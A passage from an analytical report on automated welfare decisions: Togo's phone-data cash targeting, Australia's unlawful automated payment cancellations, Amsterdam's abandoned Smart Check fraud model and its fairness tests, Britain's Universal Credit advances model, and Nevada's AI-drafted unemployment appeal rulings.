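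The advantage was smaller in a simulated national programme. There the phone model missed 50% of the poorest 29%, while paying agricultural workers missed 48%. The widely quoted 4% to 21% reduction in these errors compared with geographic methods covers both the rural and national programmes. The reduction in the rural programme was between 13% and 21%, though *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of such methods, attributes the full 4% to 21% range to that programme.

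The national programme would have done better still with a full household register and an accurate proxy means test for every household, missing 37%. Togo had no such register and could not have built one during the pandemic.

The model also went out of date quickly. When the phone records or the model was about 18 months old, the share of selected people who belonged to the target group fell by 10% to 14%, which eliminated nearly all of the advantage over geographic targeting.

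Many people dropped out before the model could rank them. Only about 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after an average of four attempts. In rural areas, 71% of men owned a phone but only 33% of women did. The researchers found that the model did not wrongly exclude women systematically more often than men, but they tested this on households with phone records, so the result provides little evidence about women who could not get a phone.

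*Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) tested the approach in Afghanistan, using an existing programme for extremely poor households. Phone data identified eligible households nearly as accurately as survey measures of consumption and wealth, and combining the two was more accurate than using either alone. These results support using phone data to supplement a household survey, or on its own when there is no time for one.

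### Finding people to pay

The Togolese model and the Californian contractor had similar error rates. Of the people the model selected, 53% were not among the poorest 29%, and at least 55% of the claims the contractor flagged as suspicious were legitimate. But a Togolese person selected by mistake received a small payment, while a Californian whose claim was wrongly flagged lost their income for several weeks and had to prove their identity to get it back.

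Using a model to find people to pay therefore makes one kind of error much less harmful, but does not help people the model fails to identify. A poor Togolese family that the model wrongly ranked as too well off received nothing, just as a wrongly refused Californian did. The family's loss was also easier to miss, because nobody had accused it of anything or taken away a payment it was already receiving.

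Novissi also rationed a fixed sum among people who had no legal right to a share. States owe unemployment insurance to everyone who qualifies, so a state could not lawfully use such a ranking to pay the top 29% and refuse the rest. It could use one to decide whose claims to pay first. Michigan did something like this in June 2020, when it released claims with types of identity query that it considered relatively low-risk. The Legislative Analyst's Office proposed a simpler alternative for California, paying people provisionally while their documents waited to be processed.

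Both approaches would attract impostors, and Togo's experience is little evidence of how well either would resist them. Novissi required voter registration and paid about $20 a month, so organised criminals had much less to gain from it than from a backdated American claim worth thousands of dollars.

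## Australia's jobseeker penalties: unlawful cancellations after Robodebt

In April 2022, less than two years after Australia closed Robodebt, a new law required officials to consider whether cancelling an unemployed person's payment was an appropriate penalty for repeatedly missing appointments or failing to meet similar requirements. The computer system kept cancelling payments without this step until July 2024. It unlawfully cut off 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

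The cancellations affected far fewer people than Robodebt did. But they continued while the Royal Commission investigated Robodebt and for almost a year after it reported, even though parliament had already passed a law that should have prevented them.

### Duties, demerits and penalties

The Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in July 2018, is the set of rules and software that Australia uses to penalise unemployed claimants who do not meet the requirements of their benefit. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy. Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt, pays the benefits and imposes the heaviest penalties. Private companies under contract to DEWR, known as providers, set most claimants' requirements and record failures to meet them.

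Claimants must agree to a job plan, apply for a set number of jobs, and attend appointments and interviews. Someone who fails to do one of these without a valid reason can receive a demerit point, and the consequences grow with repeated failures.

| Failure | Usual consequence |
|---|---|
| 1st | The claimant moves from the "green zone" to the "warning zone" |
| 3rd | The provider interviews the claimant to check whether the duties are suitable |
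| 5th | Services Australia makes its own assessment and, if it finds the claimant capable of the duties, moves them to the "penalty zone" |
| 6th | Loss of one week's payment |
| 7th | Loss of two weeks' payment |
| 8th | Cancellation, with four weeks before payments can restart and a new application |

Claimants return to the green zone if they meet every duty for six months in the warning zone or three months in the penalty zone.

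A provider's report can also lead to a suspension, which withholds payment until the claimant "reconnects", for example by attending the appointment they missed, and then receives the money in full. In the first two zones, claimants have five business days to reconnect or explain themselves before the suspension starts. In the penalty zone it starts immediately. A claimant who does not reconnect within four weeks can have the payment cancelled, even without eight failures. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS 2025) counted a million suspensions in a year.

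When the Ombudsman reported in August 2025, most people on JobSeeker, the main unemployment benefit, received between A$715.10 and A$836.50 a fortnight. Researchers put the poverty line for a single adult at A$978 a fortnight. Four weeks without payment therefore cost these claimants at least A$1,430.

### From "must" to "may"

Before the 2022 amendment, an official had to impose the penalty after finding that a claimant had persistently failed to meet their duties without a reasonable excuse. The amendment changed "must" to "may", so an official who rejected the excuse also had to decide whether the penalty was appropriate. The government's explanation of the bill gave the example of someone who missed a morning appointment but attended later that day.

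Suppose a claimant in the penalty zone misses an appointment for the third time. An officer at Services Australia asks why, decides the explanation is not a reasonable excuse, and records the failure. The software then cancels the payment automatically. Cancelling payments this way was lawful before April 2022 because the officer had nothing else to decide. Afterwards, the officer should also have considered whether four weeks without income was appropriate for this claimant, who might be at risk of homelessness or living with a violent partner. But the software and the agencies' procedures had not changed, and officers did not consider this.

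An official therefore took part in every one of these cancellations, but answered only one of the two questions the law required.

DEWR had asked for the amendment but did not expect it to change anything. Its officials wanted the law to support what they already did, such as quickly restoring a payment when a claimant had a good excuse. The wording they got was much broader. DEWR's policy staff assumed that its lawyers understood how the automated process worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. The lawyers later said the amended section was "never designed to support automation of decisions".

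Services Australia came close to catching the problem before the bill reached parliament. In April 2021 it asked DEWR about the removal of "must" and said a meeting to discuss its questions was "critically important". The two agencies met four days later. DEWR repeated that it did not intend to change any processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. The Ombudsman found no record that Services Australia had worked out for itself how the new wording would affect the software.

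### Why the checks missed it

DEWR tested each software release against its "business rules", the department's instructions for how the system should work. The Ombudsman could not establish that DEWR also tested the software against the law. If the rules still described the old procedure, the software could pass every test and cancel payments unlawfully. Services Australia checked whether legislation supported individual decisions, but its staff assumed that the automatic cancellations were lawful, so these checks were unlikely to reveal the fault.

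The 2022 Act also required the head of DEWR to make a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on matters such as fair procedure, transparency, bias and privacy. DEWR drafted the framework and consulted on it in 2022 and 2023, but postponed it after the Robodebt Royal Commission reported. DEWR wanted it to be consistent with government-wide rules on automated decisions, which were still being prepared in response to Robodebt. The Ombudsman rejected this reason because DEWR could have made the framework and revised it later.

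It is uncertain how much the framework would have helped. The Ombudsman thought the framework's safeguards could have reduced the risk of the error, but DEWR said its draft mostly put existing protections into law, and those protections had missed the fault.

### From discovery to compensation

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, 17 months after the law changed, while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to request formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the lawyers' warning. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, but concluded that it knew enough to stop once it had the draft, and that by continuing it "chose to pass the risk" to claimants.

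Even so, DEWR acted on its draft legal advice sooner than the officials in charge of Robodebt acted on theirs. The Ombudsman criticised DEWR for delay and poor communication, not for concealing the advice.

DEWR did not announce the pause. In late November 2024 it briefed the Ombudsman and added a note to its published statistics saying it had "immediately" stopped the cancellations when the problem appeared in July. The note did not mention the earlier warnings. In February 2025 Services Australia was still sending letters that threatened claimants with cancellation for their next failure. Later that month, the head of DEWR told a Senate committee that 964 people were affected. DEWR started contacting them in June 2025, three years after some had lost their payments.

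The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a second report published that December, examined how DEWR remedied the cancellations. The 964 people affected had 985 cancellations between them. By 1 December, DEWR had recommended immediate compensation in 651 cases, about two-thirds, and 604 people had received A$872,964. They received an average of about A$1,445 each, roughly the four weeks of benefit they had lost.

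DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures* explains that the department repaid people at this stage if the original decision had overlooked relevant information already in the files. It did so in about two-thirds of cases, which suggests that the missing step often mattered. The remaining claimants could send evidence of, for example, illness or lack of transport at the time. The Robodebt refunds had not depended on such evidence.

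DEWR reasoned that its compensation scheme required it to establish each person's actual loss, and that some people would have lost their payments even if an official had considered their circumstances. The Ombudsman found the approach neither fair nor reasonable, because claimants had to find old evidence to correct the agencies' mistake. DEWR did not include the cancellation date in its first letter to them.

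First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, but on average 16% of claimants using providers. The fault applied to everyone who reached the third penalty, so the disparity probably arose earlier, from differences in who received demerits and whose excuses officials accepted.

### Other faults in the software

DEWR had known about a different fault since April 2020, when its IT staff found that the software was keeping some people in the penalty zone too long. They found a second error with the same effect in June 2021. Together the two errors affected 1,165 people. DEWR did not fix them until August and September 2023, and the repairs caused a third error, which wrongly penalised 73 people. A fourth error, present since 2018, put 88 people in the penalty zone before Services Australia had finished assessing them. Brookes reported in *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*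 that DEWR repaid over A$1.2 million to 1,280 people for such faults.

The fifth error involved far more cancellations. Claimants whose payments DEWR had suspended were supposed to have four weeks to reconnect, starting when they received notice of what to do. The software counted from the notice of the original failure instead, which gave them two days too few. The error dated from December 2020, and DEWR discovered it in September 2024 while making other changes. DEWR paused these cancellations on 24 September, but the system still cancelled 45 people's payments.

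In September 2025, the Guardian reported an analysis that put the number of people illegally cut off under this rule at more than 300,000. DEWR has not published its own total. The 300,000 figure probably covers everyone whose payment DEWR cancelled under the rule, not only those who would have reconnected in the missing two days. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) counts more than 80,000 such cancellations in one year in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, and that rate would produce about 300,000 between December 2020 and the pause. Some of these people had found work and no longer needed the benefit, so the number who lost money they were entitled to could be much smaller.

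The consultancy Deloitte completed a review of the whole system for DEWR in June 2025. It found that the software was "increasingly unstable" and inconsistent with the underlying law and policy, and it could not give assurance that the software's decisions were sound. By July, DEWR had also paused the one-week and two-week penalties and the penalties for refusing or losing a job.

### Mistakes by providers

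Fixing the software would not correct the reports it received from providers. From April 2022 to July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported in the penalty zone. It rejected 27% of them, or about 4,900, after speaking to claimants. The most common reasons were a medical condition and confusion about what the claimant had to do, at 21% each.

These investigations were a normal part of the process, so the reversal rate is less likely than an appeal rate to reflect who chose to complain. The reversal rate understates the harm, because the system suspended payments in the penalty zone before anyone at Services Australia heard the claimant's explanation. The Ombudsman recommended considering five days' notice of these suspensions too.

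Many claimants should not have been given the job plans they had. Between July and September 2024, Services Australia carried out 3,820 assessments of people who had reached five demerits, and in 51% of them it found that the person could not meet the requirements in their job plan. In 60% of those cases, the main reason was information the claimant had newly disclosed. Providers may not have asked for it or passed it on, and some claimants may have been reluctant to share it.

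DEWR did little to supervise the providers. When it lacked the evidence to rate a provider's performance, its rules required a "moderate" rating, the same as for a provider that met expectations. DEWR first told the Ombudsman that an app already monitored providers for suspicious patterns, such as a sudden increase in demerits, but later said the app was unfinished.

### Which penalties have returned

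In December 2025 the government set aside A$44 million for repairs, most of it for human decision-makers, according to The Point (2026). In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), DEWR promised that officials would fully consider a claimant's circumstances before reducing or cancelling payment for not meeting these duties.

Simon Duggan, the head of DEWR, wrote in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (2026) that he planned to restart two penalties on 26 October 2026 and expected the rest to follow in the first quarter of 2027. DEWR confirmed in October that the first two had restarted. Ordinary suspensions for missed duties had continued while the penalties were paused.

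| Penalty | Paused | Status after 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation for repeated failures | July 2024 | Paused |
| Cancellation for not reconnecting within four weeks | September 2024 | Resumed |
| Cancellation or waiting period for leaving a job or losing it through misconduct | March 2025 | Paused |
| Loss of one or two weeks' payment | March 2025 | Paused |
| Suspension for refusing suitable work | July 2025 | Resumed |
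| Cancellation for refusing suitable work | July 2025 | Paused |

Before restarting, DEWR erased all recorded failures and lifted all active suspensions. It also corrected the dates in the software and rewrote its notices to explain what claimants must do and how to seek a review. Before suspending a payment, providers must now declare that they are satisfied the claimant refused suitable work.

Welfare groups on DEWR's advisory panel objected that DEWR had not answered their questions about whether the process was lawful and fair. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, says the system can again cancel payments without human oversight. DEWR has promised human decision-makers for the penalties still paused, but its listed improvements to the reconnection rule do not include an official's review of each cancellation. The reconnection rule produced more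 than 80,000 cancellations in a year, while the rule on repeated failures, which started the controversy, produced 985 in over two years.

In October 2026, DEWR began inviting people to claim compensation for faulty reconnection cancellations, though an invitation does not guarantee compensation. *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* covers payments cancelled between December 2020 and December 2025. Consultation on a new draft of the Digital Protections Framework closed on 28 September. When cancellations resumed four weeks later, DEWR was still considering the responses, and the safeguard that parliament had ordered in 2022 was not yet in force.

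## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare fraud model

Starting in 2019, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a risk score for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Before using it to screen real claims, the city chose a type of model that people can inspect, tested it for bias, sought outside advice and consulted claimants. In 2023 it tried the model on nearly 1,600 applications and stopped after it could not rule out discrimination.

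The city gave several versions of the model to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and ran tests for them on data it could not legally share. Their story appears in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the analysis behind it is in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

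### Rotterdam's earlier model

Rotterdam had taken far less care. From 2018 it used a model to rank welfare recipients for investigation, partly on their clothing and their fluency in Dutch, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) describe tests in which a financially struggling non-Dutch mother had one of the highest-risk profiles. Being young and speaking little Dutch raised her risk score further.

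The consultancy Accenture built Rotterdam's welfare fraud model. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) recounts that city officials accidentally sent reporters key information about it. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. The city has since suspended the model.

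Amsterdam had once used a cruder scorecard that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. Its officials knew about the national risk model in the childcare benefits scandal and wanted to show that a city could do better.

### How Smart Check scored an application

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to the investigations department. Investigators can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was supposed to do the first screening instead of the caseworker, flagging fewer people and finding errors in a larger share of those it flagged. The city projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

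Developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using each result to label the case as "investigation-worthy" or not. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation, so the model could pick up past biases of city staff. The training cases were also unlike ordinary claims, since more than half were labeled investigation-worthy, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

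Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so officials can see what raised or lowered a score. It used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, previous benefit applications and number of addresses on file. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who decided what to do with it.

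The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. This could not guarantee equal treatment. If recent migrants move house more often, for example, a model that uses the number of addresses will treat them differently even without data on nationality.

### The advisers and the claimants

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. In late 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, the Participation Council advised the city to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. It also objected to the use of applicants' year of birth, according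 to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform.

In response to the consultation, the developers dropped age and reduced the number of characteristics, but they continued with the model. The elected city council had even less influence, because officials told its members about the project only in March 2023, the month they had planned to start the pilot.

### Four measures of fairness

In 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year and had staff investigate those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western nationalities, and men 14% more often than women. Lighthouse Reports published four measures of how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

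| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with sound applications wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but harsher on Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag against a Dutch person was more likely to be a mistake. The figures imply that staff considered about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating. When base rates differ like this, a model usually cannot be fair on every measure.

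Suppose a city receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and 200 from group A and 100 from group B contain a serious error. In both groups, the model catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Faulty applications flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Sound applications flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Share of sound applications flagged | 10% | 10% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 33% | 53% |

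Honest applicants in both groups are equally likely to be wrongly flagged, but a much larger share of the flags in group B are wrong. To cut that share to 33% while still catching 80 faulty applications, the city could wrongly flag only 40 of group B's 900 sound applications, or 4.4%. Honest applicants in group A would then be more than twice as likely as those in group B to face a needless investigation.

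If the model catches the same share of faulty applications in both groups, the other two measures can both be equal only if the groups have the same rate of faulty applications or the model never flags a sound one. A more accurate model can still narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it says that improving one measure will always worsen another.

Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups, so it chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It considered the share of flags that were wrong to be more a measure of efficiency.

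### Reweighting the past

The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few agencies do before introducing a model. Caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than people of other nationalities, while the model had the opposite biases.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases labelled worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. For example, if staff had labelled 60 of every 100 non-Western cases and 45 of every 100 Western ones as worth investigating, the weights could make both groups count as if the figure were 50. A characteristic that only indicated which group someone belonged to would then no longer help the model predict the label.

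After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city stated in the Dutch government's algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

Other gaps widened, however. The difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of wrong flags grew substantially. Full-time parents with sound applications were already more likely than other people to be flagged, and that gap grew too. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting for nationality could still leave the model biased against, for example, women with a migration background.

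### The pilot and the decision to stop

The pilot ran on real applications until August 2023. It started in June according to Lighthouse Reports, and in April according to openresearch.amsterdam. The city had built the model to flag fewer people than caseworkers did, but it flagged more, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often.

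Lighthouse Reports thinks the model flagged too many applications because it was trained on cases in which problems were far more common, which made the threshold of 0.56 too low for ordinary applications. The city could have raised the threshold. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

Chance may have contributed to the gap between women and men. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 88 of 800 women and 72 of 800 men, or 22% more women than men. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least this large would appear nearly one time in five. The real numbers may differ, but a pilot of 1,600 applications was too small to easily distinguish bias from chance.

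The city's own evaluation was more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. The disagreement about performance is hard to resolve, partly because it is unclear what the evaluators compared the model with. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, but according to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed the same applications alongside it.

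Both accounts give the same reason for the city's decision to stop. The city had made preventing discrimination a condition of going ahead, and Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, could not say "definitely" that the model met it. He wanted another 12 months of testing. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project instead, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

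Amsterdam then went back to screening by caseworkers. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

### Britain's Universal Credit models

DWP, Britain's welfare department, has continued to use a model despite finding disparities. Since 2021 the model has screened requests for Universal Credit advances, which new claimants can receive before their first regular payment. In November 2026 DWP told MPs it was live-testing a model to choose Universal Credit claims for review.

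A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI had been used to refer for investigation since 2023, and with what results for different groups. DWP's answer, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures and said the department did not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That can be true even though the advances model selects claims, because they go to an official who decides whether to pay.

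DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) assesses the model's fairness in the year to March 2025. DWP does not show officials the risk rating or tell them when the model has selected a case. It also sends them some low-risk requests chosen at random, which helps reveal fraud the model misses. These are sensible protections against automation bias. Honest claimants whom the model flagged typically waited one extra day for their money.

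Requests the model flagged were 2.9 times as likely to lead to a finding of fraud as requests in a random sample. But if 2% of all requests were fraudulent, only 5.8% of the flags would be right. DWP told MPs that it has no random checking programme to measure the exact proportion of fraudulent requests, and infers it from its wider statistics.

DWP compared groups in two ways. In the table, a figure of 2 would mean twice the rate in the comparison group. A referral counts as correct if an official then refused the advance, even if the refusal was wrong.

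| Group | Compared with | Chance of referral | Chance that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single people | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Older claimants fared worst. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and its referrals of the older group were much less likely to be correct. For people over 65, the referral figure was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

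DWP regards a result as good if both figures are above 1 or both are below it. This test is too lenient. The model passes it for couples, even though it referred them nearly as often as single people and those referrals were correct only about a quarter as often as referrals of single people.

The result for nationality did not pass DWP's test. Referrals of foreign and British claimants were about equally likely to be correct, but the model referred foreign claimants more than twice as often, so it also wrongly referred them more than twice as often. Amsterdam had tried to close this kind of gap. Britain's Independent Monitoring Authority looked into possible discrimination against certain nationalities in the handling of advances, sought assurance from DWP and took no further action (IMA, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

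DWP concluded that there was minimal concern about discrimination, kept using the model and promised to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, that found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

Outsiders have struggled to check DWP's conclusions. DWP withholds even the model's name from its official transparency record. According to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, DWP also went to court to try to keep details of the model's data risks secret. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that DWP agreed to publish its bias analyses after parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded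 that the department "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning".

### Would caseworkers or random checks be fairer?

DWP argues that the alternatives to the model are worse. Without checks it would pay fraudsters, and demanding full evidence from everyone would delay every honest claimant. Random checks would give everyone the same chance of selection, but on DWP's figures staff would have to check 2.9 times as many people to find the same amount of fraud, and most of the extra people would be honest. The sums at stake are large. DWP overpaid £6.7 billion of Universal Credit, or 8.5% of spending on the benefit, in the year ending in 2026, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026).

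Intuition is not neutral either. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that by stopping the pilot, the city was also choosing to return to a biased process. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than officials, whose bias the city had not systematically tried to correct.

Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the caseworkers' process was discriminatory. Her group had always said so, but did not see this as a reason to automate the process. Henk Kroon, who assists claimants at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls", making mistakes harder to correct. De Zwart doubted that a government may legitimately judge people by others' past behavior. A model that outperforms the caseworkers does not answer these objections,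 which concern whether claimants should be subjected to this suspicion at all.

The comparison with caseworkers also takes the harm of an investigation as given. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a 64-year-old woman says that a review of her Universal Credit claim, which began in August 2024, led her to attempt suicide. Her doctor warned DWP that she was at risk. DWP still started another review less than three months after the first ended, and a third in November 2026. There is no sign that a model selected her, but a review can do this kind of damage however DWP chooses its cases.

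De Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A similar algorithm could help in Britain, where the National Audit Office reports that claimants missed out on an estimated £3.7 billion in the year ending in 2026 because of their own mistakes, such as failing to report a change in circumstances. DWP could also prevent some errors without predicting anyone's behaviour. It overpaid £62 million that year because it failed to account for people's income from other benefits, much of which was already in its records.

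## Nevada's generative AI for unemployment appeals

Amsterdam's model selected applications for an official to examine, whereas Nevada uses AI much later, to draft rulings on unemployment appeals. In March 2026 the state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) was rolling out a tool, built with Google, that reads the record of a hearing and recommends whether the claimant should be paid. A human referee must approve every ruling. Gizmodo's 2024 article *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* described it as the first system of its kind in the country.

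### From the hearing to the ruling

The hearing still takes place before a referee, a state employee with specialist knowledge of unemployment law. The claimant and any other parties give evidence, usually over Zoom. Before DETR had the tool, the referee then reviewed the record, looked up the law and wrote a decision within 30 days.

The tool now drafts a ruling that approves, denies or modifies the claim. It receives the hearing transcript and case documents, and searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals for relevant passages. A language model then writes the draft using the case materials and these passages. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, gives the model legal texts to work from, so it depends less on what it learned in training.

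The referee checks the draft and the law it cites, then signs it. If the referee disagrees with the draft, they revise it, and DETR investigates the discrepancy.

Suppose a hotel cleaner says she quit because her manager kept changing her shifts, while the hotel says she stopped coming to work. The tool can find the rule on when a worker may quit and still receive benefits, along with earlier rulings on similar facts. But the outcome depends on whom the referee believes, and a text message in the file might settle that. If the tool overlooks the message, it could produce a well-written draft that applies the correct rule but gets the facts wrong.

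### A backlog that shrank before the rollout

DETR began working with Google in September 2023, while it was still clearing the backlog of more than 40,000 appeals left by the 2020 surge. By the summer of 2024 the backlog was down to just over 10,000, including about 1,500 from the pandemic, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. In September 2024, DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, told Gizmodo that fewer than 5,000 remained.

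The state had approved the $1 million contract with Google only a month earlier. DETR expected to launch the tool within months, but it took about a year and a half because the drafts were not accurate enough. Sewell said teaching the AI to make accurate rulings was "taking a lot longer than we thought". By March 2026 the price had risen to $2.6 million, of which DETR had spent about $1.1 million, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

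In May 2025 Carl Stanfield, chief information officer of the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR), told Route Fifty that the backlog was "pretty much caught up" and that what once took a referee hours now took five minutes. *Transforming Public Service*, DETR's entry for a 2025 award, claimed that the tool had cut decision times by up to 75%. Yet in March 2026 DETR was still testing the tool on old appeals and preparing to put it into use. The tool therefore cannot explain most of the fall in the backlog, and the 75% figure probably comes from trials.

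### What the 90% clause measures

The contract required a 90% success rate, meaning that state workers judged the tool's decision correct nine times out of ten. Sewell wanted the actual rate to be a bit higher. During testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents in an appeal. Sewell said DETR had fixed both problems.

A referee can check a wrong citation by looking up the law, but can't tell from the draft that the AI overlooked a document. Legal research tools can also overlook relevant laws. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested three systems on questions about state unemployment law. On one question, the commercial product Lexis+ AI found only six of the ten states on a U.S. Department of Labor list, though it also found two that the department had missed. Searching the laws of every state differs from finding the right Nevada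 rule, but in both cases the reader sees only what the search returned.

The 90% figure also depends on whether state workers judged the drafts correctly, and it does not show whether the tool makes referees more accurate. Suppose the tool drafts 1,000 rulings and 100 are wrong. If referees correct 80 of those and leave the good drafts alone, 20 wrong rulings go out. If they correct only 30, then 70 go out. If referees working alone would have made 50 mistakes in the same cases, the tool would improve accuracy only if they caught more than half of its errors.

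If the model invents a fact and the referee signs the ruling, a court may be unable to overturn it. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact.

### When the tool saves time

DETR's estimates of the time saved have varied widely. In 2024 Stanfield said the average decision took three hours without AI and five minutes with it. In 2025 he estimated two minutes for the draft and three to five for the referee's check. By 2026 an agency spokesperson estimated about five minutes for the draft and 10 to 30 for human review. The table uses the more cautious 2026 figures and counts a day as eight working hours.

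| Type of decision | Without the tool | Draft and review | Effect |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Simplest | 10 minutes | 15–35 minutes | 5–25 minutes slower |
| Average, by DETR's 2024 estimate | 3 hours | 15–35 minutes | About 2½ hours faster |
| Many witnesses and documents | Up to a day | 15–35 minutes | Over 7 hours faster |

The tool may therefore slow down the simplest cases. It appears to save the most time on complex ones, but those are the hardest to check. Nobody can reread the transcript of a five-hour hearing, examine the documents and verify the law in 30 minutes.

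Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that the promised savings are possible only "if the review is very cursory". This is too sweeping, because the referee can also save time on drafting. Suppose a decision takes three hours, with 90 minutes for reading the record, 30 for researching the law and 60 for writing. A referee who still reads everything, but spends 15 minutes checking the law and five on the draft, needs 110 minutes. That saves 70 minutes without any loss of care. Cutting the total to 35 minutes saves another 75, but only because the referee spends much less time on the record.

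Referees have an advantage over someone reviewing an unfamiliar file because, as Stanfield pointed out, they took part in the hearing and know what to look for. A referee who remembers the cleaner's testimony may spot a false statement about it without rereading the transcript. Memory helps most soon after the hearing, and helps less with a document that nobody discussed there.

DETR's claim that the process is four times faster is more plausible than its five-minute figure. A fourfold speedup would cut the average decision from three hours to 45 minutes, leaving about 40 minutes for review. But the tool does not shorten hearings, so if claimants are mostly waiting for a hearing date, faster drafting will help them much less than these figures suggest.

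### How well people check AI advice

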